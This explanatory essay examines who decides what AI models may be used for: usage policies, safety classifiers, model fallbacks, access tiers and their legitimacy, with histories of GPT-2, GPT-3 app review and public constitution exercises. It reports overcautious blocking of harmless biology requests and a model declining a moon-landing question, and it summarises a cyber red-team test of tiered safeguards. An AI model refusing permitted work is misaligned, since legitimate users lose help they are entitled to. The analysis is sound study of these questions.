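# Who decides what AI models may be used for: company restrictions, their legitimacy and accountability to users

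## How AI companies restrict use, and what would make a restriction legitimate

A usage restriction is any limit that a developer sets on what its AI model will do, for whom, or where. Some restrictions cover plainly criminal requests, such as help with fraud. Others cover dual-use work, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, as much of virology and computer security can. Companies set most restrictions alone, and no outside body can require, review or reverse them. The practice became controversial in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text-writing model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. By 2026 the leading models could do expert work in biology and hacking, and governments, scientists and the companies' own customers had joined the argument.

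Suppose a student and a virologist both ask about influenza using Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in 2026. The student asks why last year's vaccine may not work this year. The virologist asks for help with an experiment on how mutations change the virus. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the student's question is educational, so Fable 5 answers it. The virologist's question counts as dual-use, so the system passes it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, even though the virologist has the training and laboratory for the work.

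A real virologist and someone posing as one can send the same request. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it is meant to stop. The company also judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious person significant uplift, meaning help beyond what other sources would give. A real virologist can still get strong models with looser biology safeguards if she passes the checks of Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

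### The layers of restriction

The outermost layer of restriction is a contract. Every customer accepts a usage policy, which sets out what users may and may not do with a model, and the company writes and revises that policy itself. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds anyone who sends text to its products, including people who reach Claude through another firm's app. It forbids, for example, altering a biological agent to make it spread more easily. Anyone can read the policy online, but it does not list the agreements in which Anthropic may set different limits for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

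Developers also train models to refuse certain kinds of request by rewarding refusals during training. The company chooses the examples and the grading instructions. The model often gives the user a short explanation for a refusal, but it generates that explanation the same way as any other text, so it may not match the rule the trainers had in mind. Models also generalize beyond their training examples, so they refuse some requests that nobody at the company decided they should refuse.

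Safety classifiers are separate automated systems that screen requests and answers and can block them. To decide what the classifier for Fable 5 should block, Anthropic's staff wrote a list of rules, which the company calls a constitution, and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then produced training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier on them. The classifier deliberately blocks a margin of requests that are very likely harmless. Some false positives (harmless requests that the classifier blocks) therefore result from policy and would remain even if the classifier worked perfectly.

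Users can learn the broad categories, such as virology and toxicology, but not exactly which requests within them are restricted. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check uploaded files, search results and stored memory as well as what users type. For its Opus models, the company is also factoring in "account trust signals", which Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* does not define. Two people who type the same question may therefore be treated differently, and neither can find out why.

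When a request to Fable 5 is flagged, the system usually falls back to a less capable model instead of refusing. In Anthropic's own apps, a notice announces the switch and a label shows which model answered. Customers who call the model from their own software, through the API, get no answer unless they have set up a fallback themselves. The switch has not always been easy to spot. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, described how Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded it in a separate log, which testers had to search to learn which model they had been testing. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before any answer appears, and says this is a way to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

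Account bans apply to a whole person or organisation. Anthropic's policy lets it warn a user it suspects of a violation, slow their service, or suspend or end their access, and sets no standard of proof. Triggering a classifier does not by itself count as a violation. A user whose service is slowed might mistake the penalty for an ordinary fault.

Regional exclusion depends on where the user is. Anthropic decides which countries it serves and publishes the list, and its usage policy forbids customers from helping anyone get around the restriction. Governments are sometimes involved in these restrictions. The United States placed export controls on one model, Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for some American organisations only after the government approved, according to the announcements collected in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

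Companies use access tiers to set different restrictions for different customers before they make any requests. A trusted access programme loosens restrictions for users whose identity and work the company has checked. The tiers may use the same model. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, are the same model with different safeguards.

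The access tier a company grants a customer can largely determine what the same model will do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage cyber challenges, with five attempts at each. The safeguards for ordinary customers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the tier for teams that protect their own systems, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, which also permits authorised simulated attacks, the safeguards blocked nothing and the model completed 34 attempts. Ten challenges of this kind reveal little about routine defensive work, which Defense Access does permit.

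Anthropic sets the criteria for these tiers and vets the applicants. For the highest tier, which covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank networks, it does so together with the US government. Individual researchers cannot currently get Red Team Access. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme for biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The criteria are public, but OpenAI can suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", so a customer who meets all of them can still lose access.

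### Wisdom, entitlement and accountability

An argument about a restriction is often three arguments at once. One is about whether the restriction is wise. In the virologist's case, that depends largely on how much uplift Fable 5 gives, how many harmless requests the classifier blocks, and how much this slows medical work. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology blocked, and in August 2026 it cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. The company had therefore come to think it could do without most of the original fallbacks. The launch decision may still have been right, since Anthropic says the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months.

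Whether Anthropic is entitled to draw the line is a separate question from whether the line is a good one. A passer-by may direct traffic well without the authority to do it, and a body that is entitled to decide can still decide badly. Accountability is a third question, because the virologist could agree with the line, and agree that Anthropic may draw it, and still object that nobody outside the company can hold it accountable for a mistake.

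Confusing these questions leads to bad arguments on both sides. Evidence that a model is dangerous supports restricting it, but doesn't establish who should set the restriction. Similarly, false positives count against a classifier without giving any reason to think a government agency would build a better one.

### Four accounts of rightful power

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate over a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. A patient following a pharmacist's dosage instructions is a simple example. This test applies separately to each person and subject, so the same body can have authority over one user but not another.

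This makes the opening case awkward for Anthropic. The virologist already has strong reasons not to release knowledge that could start an epidemic. The company's rules have authority over her only if following them serves those reasons better than relying on her own training, which seems doubtful in her own field. A defender of the rules would answer that they exist because nobody at Anthropic can tell her from an impostor, not to correct her judgement, and that she has reason to accept a rule that works well across everyone who might send her question. Raz's theory allows for that answer, because he thought coordinating people was one of the things authorities do best. But his theory concerns directives, which a person can follow or ignore, so it fits a usage policy better than a classifier, which blocks the virologist whether she accepts its rules or not.

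The philosopher Seth Lazar, who writes about the power that computing systems give to the people who run them, asks more broadly what people use power for, how they use it, and who they are. Preventing a pandemic is a good purpose, but for Lazar a good purpose is not enough by itself. It leaves open whether the company applies its rules fairly and consistently, and whether a private firm is the right body to hold such power at all.

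*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Allen Buchanan and Robert O. Keohane, 2006) examines bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for people who never elected them. It uses "legitimacy" to mean the right to rule, which an institution can lack even if most people believe it has it. Ruling means issuing rules and trying to secure compliance through penalties or benefits. When an institution is legitimate, people have reason to accept its rules and other decisions, or at least not to interfere, even when they disagree with them. A club member who has agreed to the club's rules has such a reason. Legitimacy requires less than justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and would never agree to support any institution if it had to be just first.

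Buchanan and Keohane propose three criteria:

- The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights.
- It must provide benefits that no feasible and morally acceptable alternative would provide significantly better.
- Its conduct must match its declared procedures and goals.

An institution that meets more of these criteria, and meets them more fully, has a stronger claim to legitimacy. But outsiders often cannot check whether it meets any of them, so the two also require it to provide information. It should publicly justify its more controversial policies and give critics the chance to respond in good time. It should also let outsiders contest the terms of its accountability, including who gets to judge it. Persistent refusal to release the information outsiders need creates a presumption that the institution is illegitimate.

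The Fable 5 biology rules meet some of these conditions fairly well. Anthropic published its reasons, admitted that the rules hinder biologists and narrowed the block within weeks. But the capability tests behind the rules are the company's own, and the evidence that the arrangement is better than any alternative is mainly the company's word. The rules also lack democratic consent. Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights continue to consent to it, and no legislature has voted on the line between the student's question and the virologist's.

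*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between two parties, which Bovens calls the actor and the forum. The actor must account for what it has done and give its reasons, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may suffer consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, and the consequences can be as informal as bad publicity. Bovens argues that without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information.

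Much of what AI companies do for their critics falls short of accountability. Announcing safeguards provides transparency, which Bovens regards as a precondition of accountability, but no particular forum has to examine the announcement. Asking experts to comment on a classifier's rules is consultation, which informs a decision before it is made, whereas accountability comes afterward. The "Send feedback" button that Anthropic offers a blocked user lets her report a mistake but gives her no power to demand an answer or impose consequences. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* also distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A company can show the virtue by being conscientious and open to criticism even if no one has the power to call it to account.

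AI companies answer to investors, large customers, the press, and regulators with general powers over business. Buchanan and Keohane observed something similar at the World Bank, which was highly accountable to its largest donors, but this did little to ensure that the people affected by its rules had a meaningful part in them. The virologist's position is much closer to that of the people affected than to that of the donors.

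### The freedom to decline

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions set up by states, and Bovens wrote about public authority in the European Union. A company can fairly object that none of their work applies to a private seller.

The objection is a strong one. Anthropic built its models and pays for the computers that run them, so when it refuses to sell a particular use, it takes away nothing the customer owned. Customers accept the terms before they start and can leave whenever they like. A seller who can foresee that a product will help somebody build a weapon shares the blame if it sells the product anyway. A chemical supplier needs no public mandate to turn away a suspicious order, and most people would think badly of one that filled it. Forcing Anthropic to serve everyone would make it take part in uses it believes are dangerous.

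Another argument for this side comes from Buchanan and Keohane themselves, who warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution has a duty to provide something merely because it can and nobody else does. Anthropic could give the virologist its best model, but that alone does not mean it owes her the model. A practical worry is that a company required to defend every refusal before an outside body would have a reason to refuse less often, even where it ought to refuse more.

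A company's ownership of its product and its customers' consent to the terms are probably enough to justify restrictions on an ordinary product in a competitive market. This justification is less convincing when there are few substitutes and people need the service for research or defence. Consent is the weakest part. Buchanan and Keohane observe that a weak state hardly joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily, because it would lose too much by staying out, and that consent gives legitimacy only when it is substantially voluntary. A hospital's security team, facing attackers who use advanced AI, may have similarly little choice about accepting the terms of the few firms that sell comparable tools. Private ownership has also not always given a business the legal right to refuse customers. The common law long required privately owned inns and carriers to serve travellers who could pay.

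How much a blocked user loses depends heavily on the work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks for AI agents, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, so the public safeguards barely reduce performance on that kind of work. In the test of cyber operations, the model had no successes with an ordinary customer's access and 34 with Red Team Access.

The virologist also has partial substitutes. She can still use Opus 5, and she could apply for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model for the life sciences, which became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). But a paid subscription does not bring access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, and the separate plan for academic laboratories is open only to those at US universities.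 Because several developers each vet customers in their own way, a researcher without an institution behind her may be refused by one after another.

The argument from freedom to decline faces a further difficulty, because the companies do more than decline. OpenAI asks biology customers to attest that they have misconduct policies, controls against insider threats and a named person in charge of them, and requires them to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic requires customers to have a qualified person review AI-generated advice on matters such as medical treatment, hiring and tenancy before anyone relies on it, and to tell the person affected that AI played a part. These may well be good rules, but they govern how laboratories, clinics and landlords conduct their business, and the penalty for breaking them is loss of access. That comes close to what Buchanan and Keohane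 mean by ruling.

Suppliers in other trades also impose conditions, and that does not make them governments. The reply therefore supports the claim that a company owes the people it turns away a justification, and a fuller one the more they depend on what it sells, but it does not prove that the company must sell to everyone.

### Tests for a restriction

Six tests follow from these accounts, and each can be put to a particular decision.

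- Stated reasons: has the company published its reasons, in enough detail for an expert to dispute them?
- Consistency: does it follow its own published rules, and does it treat similar requests and similar customers alike? Special terms for favoured customers need a reason that the company could defend in public.
- Competence: does the company know the field well enough to tell dangerous work from harmless work, and does its line do so better than the judgement of the people it restricts?
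- Conflict of interest: does the company gain from the restriction in ways that have nothing to do with safety? Anthropic's public models fall back on much of drug design while the company pursues drug research of its own. It has built a laboratory for physical biology experiments and has announced plans for drug programmes, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, although a spokesperson said that the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. None of this is evidence that commercial motives shaped the biology rules, but it is a good reason for somebody without a stake to look at them.
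- Review: can an affected user get the restriction explained, reviewed or corrected, which is what recourse means here, and does the reviewer have the power to change the result?
- Exit: can a blocked user get comparable help elsewhere, and at what cost in money, time and quality? The harder it is to leave, the more the other five tests matter.

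## 2019 to 2022: staged releases and case-by-case approval

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, which could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full version, the training data and the training code, so at first the restriction applied to everyone outside the company.

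### Withholding GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected other researchers could rebuild the model, so withholding it could only limit who had it first and give people time to prepare.

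People working on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Many machine-learning researchers saw it as a bid for publicity and complained that they could not replicate or verify the work. The digital-rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He thought that society has to restrict access to physically destructive technologies such as engineered viruses, but that tools for deception lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. He also thought none of OpenAI's samples were good enough for a malicious user, and that if the company still wanted a delay, it should commit to a release date. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t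 Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Zhang's comparison has a weakness, because knowing that fake text exists does not help a reader tell which text is fake. Researchers at Cornell University, working with OpenAI, found that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI noted that a person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would.

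OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code written for the purpose and no actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered not accurate enough to rely on by itself.

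This evidence doesn't settle whether the delay was worthwhile. The lack of known misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the danger was slight all along, and OpenAI conceded that it could not see every threat. The credibility scores slightly support the sceptics, since people gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the version that had been public since August. Other groups had also released larger models in the meantime. Withholding the full model for the last few months probably prevented very little, though OpenAI could not have known that in February.

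OpenAI also chose the outside researchers who studied the unreleased model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board". Auditors who depend on a developer for early access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

### Approval before launch

From June 2020, OpenAI gave customers access to its next model, GPT-3, through an API and never offered it as a download. OpenAI gave three reasons. Selling access would pay for its research, most organisations could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could cut off a customer who misused the API but could not recall a model that people had downloaded. Both the commercial and the safety reasons favoured an API, so outsiders could not tell which mattered more to OpenAI.

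OpenAI reviewed every application before it could go live. Reviewers asked whether the company supported the proposed use, how risky it was, who the end users were and how the developer would deal with misuse. They were especially wary of open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of whatever text they liked. OpenAI could end access for harassment, spam, radicalisation or intentional deception.

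Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, warned developers that they had to go through OpenAI's review to find out whether it would allow their app. OpenAI asked for a LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration and plans for growth on the review form, according to Packt's *Completing the pre-launch review request*. In the OpenAI forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer quoted a rule under which the company "sometimes" approved summarising tools that accepted no more than a paragraph, or 150 tokens (roughly 110 words).

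In another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that the rules had changed halfway through building a product, for reasons that seemed arbitrary. A reply quoted OpenAI's documentation on the risks, which included false medical information and encouragement of self-harm. Participants then discussed chatbots that play characters in games, where a false statement does little damage, and the ban on romantic conversation, which one participant attributed to fear of bad publicity. Developers could dispute OpenAI's published reasons, but OpenAI wrote the rules, judged the applications and could change both the rules and its decisions.

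In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, crediting better safeguards, and published a list of prohibited content. It covered all sexual content except sex education and wellness, because OpenAI could not yet reliably tell harmful from acceptable material. Apps operating at scale still needed approval. However, Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) reported that a company executive described the rate of misuse found so far as "really, really low".

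OpenAI required prior approval for almost another year. The change log in its *Usage policies* shows that from 25 October 2022 developers could launch without waiting for an answer, and that from 9 November they no longer had to register their apps. OpenAI would monitor for violations instead. Three weeks later it launched ChatGPT, the kind of open-ended chatbot it had long discouraged customers from building. By then OpenAI had trained its models to refuse many harmful requests, and it could monitor how people used its own product. Developers it had rejected in 2021 could still question whether ChatGPT had gone through the same review as their apps.

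### Project December

The game designer Jason Rohrer ran into these rules with Project December, a website he opened in 2020 using a borrowed test account. Visitors could chat with characters powered by GPT-3, such as the friendly Samantha, or create their own. Joshua Barbeau used it to simulate his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. In *The Simulation of Jessica*, the journalist Jason Fagone (2021) described the comfort Barbeau took from the conversations and quoted one of his fiancée's sisters, who asked whether a bereaved person would have to grieve again if the AI stopped being available.

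OpenAI soon warned Rohrer that he would have to halt the service unless he recorded and monitored users' conversations. He told the podcast DevNews that he did not want to, because it would grossly violate their privacy. By his account, the company feared that a depressed user might ask a chatbot whether to kill himself and get a yes, or that someone might ask it how to vote. Gadgets 360 (2021) reported that OpenAI told him to dilute the project or shut it down, and then told him he could no longer use its technology. On 1 September 2021 Rohrer posted a screenshot of OpenAI's email and called it Samantha's "death sentence". Ten days later he alleged that OpenAI was searching customers' prompts for her name and closing the accounts that used it.

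Almost all of this comes from Rohrer, and even by his account OpenAI had a reasonable case. Its published rules allowed it to cut off applications with too few safeguards, and Project December let strangers create almost any character and confide in it. Rohrer conceded that the site had survived by escaping the company's notice. OpenAI warned him and set conditions he could have met. But those conditions would have required monitoring grieving people's private conversations, and OpenAI alone decided whether the added safety was worth the loss of privacy, without involving Barbeau or the other users.

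Rohrer had already connected the site to GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and the site could also run on GPT-2. Both models were much weaker than GPT-3.

### Structured access and open release

OpenAI could cut Rohrer off from GPT-3 but not from GPT-2, because anyone could keep a copy of it. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers should want the kind of control OpenAI had over GPT-3. A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Once a developer publishes the file, users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards or pass it on to others, and the developer cannot take it back.

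Publishing only part of the information about a model cannot enable its good uses without also enabling harmful ones. Microsoft researchers tried partial publication with the chatbot DialoGPT, releasing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could generate no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. If people instead use a model through an interface, without holding the file, the developer can vet them, permit some purposes and forbid others, watch for misuse, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane did not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access, partly because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks.

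He acknowledged the criticism that this gives developers a great deal of power, which they may use in their own commercial interest and without accountability. He first answered that others could set the rules. Governments already forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, and they or independent civil society bodies could set standards for access to AI. A shared organisation could also host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities.

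Shevlane's other answer was that open release does not distribute power as widely as people assume. It lets each user use the technology freely, but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. People who already have power may also gain the most. Employers, for example, can use AI to monitor their staff, who can hardly do the same to them. This is a good reply to the claim that open release is democratic in itself, but a weaker defense of the arrangement for GPT-3, whose customers could not use the model freely and had no say over how others used it.

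In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which sold access to language models, published joint recommendations for deploying them. They advised developers to publish usage guidelines and enforce them through measures such as content filters, monitoring and approval of applications before launch. They also encouraged developers to share what they learned about misuse. The recommendations were voluntary and did not create an outside body to hear complaints like Rohrer's.

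Image generators soon allowed a direct comparison of the two approaches. OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in March 2022, added people gradually, and dropped the waiting list that September, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Stability AI also began by hosting its rival model, Stable Diffusion, but planned to publish the weights (the trained parameters) afterwards. Someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The company published the model in August under a licence that prohibited certain uses, but it could not see what people did with their copies, and users could switch off the filter for sexual images. The main attraction of the open approach was that artists and programmers could adapt the model without asking anyone.

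### The unilateralist's curse

People who thought the release unwise could not reverse Stability AI's decision, even though it affected them. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied situations like this, in which any one of several well-meaning parties can make a decision that affects them all.

Suppose five developers could each release the same model, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Each independently estimates the value of release, with random errors that follow a bell curve, and releases the model if its estimate is positive. Assume the true value is one standard deviation of those errors below zero. A developer then releases the model only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which has a probability of about 0.16. The probability that all five hold back is 0.84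 to the fifth power, or about 0.42, so even if none of them is greedy or reckless, the probability that at least one releases the model is about 58%. With ten developers, it would be 82%.

Requiring every developer to agree creates the opposite problem. If a release would be beneficial by the same margin, each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly objecting, and the chance that at least one vetoes it is again 58%. The table shows the probability of each mistake under four decision rules, assuming that the developers' errors are independent.

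| Who decides | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release does not |
|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five can release | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any one of five can veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 3% |

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that parties in this position act less readily on their own judgement, for example by deferring to a majority vote. The release of GPT-2 came close to testing this recommendation. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, but decided against it after talking to the company and other researchers. Deferring to a majority is also risky because its members can share a bias, and Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the vote should include everyone the decision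 affects or only those able to act.

A usage restriction binds only the company's own users, so it differs from both the release case and the veto case. If five companies sell equally capable models and four refuse a task, people can use the fifth, so the most permissive company determines what is available. In the example, there is a 58% chance that at least one company permits a harmful use, and a chance of about one in 10,000 that all five wrongly refuse a beneficial one. A company can later withdraw its permission or choose whom to serve, which it cannot do with a model it has published.

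If all five companies instead followed one shared judgement with the same 16% chance of being wrong, the chance that a harmful use was available would fall from 58% to 16%, but the chance that a beneficial use was unavailable would rise from one in 10,000 to 16%. Joint principles like those of 2022 can therefore make restrictions more effective, but they can also make mistaken ones harder to avoid.

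A company well ahead of its rivals has the same effect without any coordination, because nobody else can supply what it refuses. Anthropic was in roughly this position in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos to selected organisations. Open-weight models now give many blocked users an alternative, but how much that helps depends on how far those models lag behind on the user's task. In 2021, GPT-J was so far behind GPT-3 that Rohrer could not keep Samantha as he knew her after losing one supplier.

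## 2023 to 2025: usage policies, public consultations and company risk thresholds

After OpenAI stopped approving applications one by one in late 2022, developers had to judge for themselves whether its general list of prohibited uses covered their products. A developer who judged wrongly might find out only when OpenAI closed her account.

Individual approval could hardly have continued anyway. By the end of 2023, more than 100 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and most of them just typed requests into a chat window, with no application for anyone to review. General written rules are easy to apply to that many people, but they take little account of who is asking or why, which OpenAI's reviewers had at least considered.

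### What the written rules prohibited

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, by Klyman (2024) at Stanford, compared the usage policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. It listed the 127 distinct uses that at least one developer prohibited and recorded which policies named each one. Anthropic's policy named the most, at 69. OpenAI's and Cohere's named 46 each, Perplexity's named 12, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models in Abu Dhabi, named six. The developers differed even on some serious risks.

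| Prohibited use | Policies that name it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment and abuse | 26 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content, such as campaigning | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Content that promotes eating disorders | 4 |

Developers with short lists of prohibited uses still ban much of what the longer lists spell out, because all 30 policies prohibit illegal content. This general ban also weakens Klyman's inference that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm. He based it on the finding that more policies name misinformation than child sexual abuse. But child sexual abuse material is illegal nearly everywhere, so a developer prohibits it even without naming it, while much misinformation is legal and has to be named to be banned. OpenAI's *Model Spec*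 (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, provides better evidence for Klyman's view. Its goals include protecting OpenAI "from legal and reputational harm".

Klyman also measured agreement between each pair of policies as the share of the 127 uses that both named or both left out. Anthropic's policy had less than 60% agreement with those of six other developers whose models Amazon's cloud service also distributed. The measure overstates agreement between short policies because it counts uses that neither names. The developer Together named seven uses and the Technology Innovation Institute six, so they would agree on 114 of the 127 even if their lists had nothing in common. Still, a distributor such as Amazon would have to enforce several quite different sets of rules, and Klyman found little evidence that distributors did so.

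Some of the rules protect the developer's business. Six policies prohibit training another model on the developer's outputs, and another 16 prohibit building a competing service. Other rules are meant for safety but are too broad. Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited dangerous activities, including the operation of "heavy machinery", without defining the term. Klyman pointed out that a robotics company could plausibly break this rule by using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. Bans on content about illegal drugs can also restrict organisations that help people with addictions stay safer.

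Large customers could sometimes negotiate exceptions in private contracts, while individual users had to accept the policy as written. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted the line in its policy that prohibited "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier.

Developers published their rules but very little about what happened to people who broke them. Klyman cited transparency reports covering 14 developers. Ten disclosed general details of enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a justification. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Outsiders therefore could not check whether a company treated similar users alike. Klyman suspected that some policies were mainly public relations, since an unenforced rule places no burden on the company. But he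 thought that business customers would mostly comply even without enforcement, because they want to avoid legal risk.

### The medical-advice rule of October 2025

In the autumn of 2025 many people mistook a new usage policy, which binds users, for a change in how ChatGPT would answer.

On 29 October OpenAI merged its separate policies for ChatGPT, the API and its services as a whole into one list. The list prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Within days, social media posts and some news outlets reported that ChatGPT would no longer give medical advice. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, replied that this was false and that the model's behaviour had not changed.

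OpenAI's previous policy had already prohibited developers from providing tailored medical advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the developer disclosed the use of AI. OpenAI then moved the rule into a list that covered everyone, which made it look like a new limit on patients.

Almost nothing changed for patients at home, who could still ask ChatGPT what a blood test result meant or what to ask their doctor. The rule mattered more to people who used OpenAI's models to advise others, such as the founder of a symptom-checking app, who had to guess how much of a doctor's time would count as "appropriate involvement". OpenAI is partly to blame for the false reports, because an ordinary reader could not tell from the policy whether ChatGPT would stop answering health questions.

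### Asking the public

In 2023 OpenAI invited outside teams to ask the public about medical advice from AI models. This was one of several attempts by AI companies to involve outsiders in writing their rules. Most of these attempts dealt with how a model should answer rather than who may use it and for what.

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a written list of principles, called a constitution. During training, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and Claude learns from those judgements. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, asked Americans to write an alternative list. The project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explained that the method was appealing because the public can understand written principles and a developer can train a model on them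 directly.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organisations recruited 1,002 adults who were representative of the country in age, gender, income and region. The organisations accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because many participants in pilot runs without that filter submitted off-topic statements. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

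Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and proposals that training could not carry out. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, one about twice as large as the other. Each statement received a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution, which is roughly what it would get if 85% of each group agreed. This gave the smaller group more protection than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 77% of all voters support it, but it scores only 0.38 and fails. The method does not protect a minority too small to form its own group, as virologists would be in almost any national sample.

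The researchers chose the cut-off, which had no democratic basis, so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public constitution and the other Anthropic's. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model, 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution declined to answer.

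The accounts differ on harmlessness. Huang and colleagues reported a barely significant gap of 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. A gap of that size means that one model would win about 53% of comparisons. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reported no significant difference. In both accounts, the public's principles produced a usable model with little or no measured loss of harmlessness.

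Anthropic kept the final say. Both models trained in the exercise were small and built for research, and Claude continued to use the company's constitution. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. Participants also had no say over access to AI. One of them proposed barring people with criminal records from using it, but the moderators removed the statement, so at least one proposed usage restriction never reached a vote. The moderators had a fair technical reason, since a model cannot learn who its users are by comparing two answers.

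OpenAI's programme addressed usage restrictions more directly. In May 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would design and test a democratic process for setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) suggested questions such as when assistants should be allowed to give medical, financial or legal advice, and which categories of content developers should limit or deny. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish a report by October. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being.

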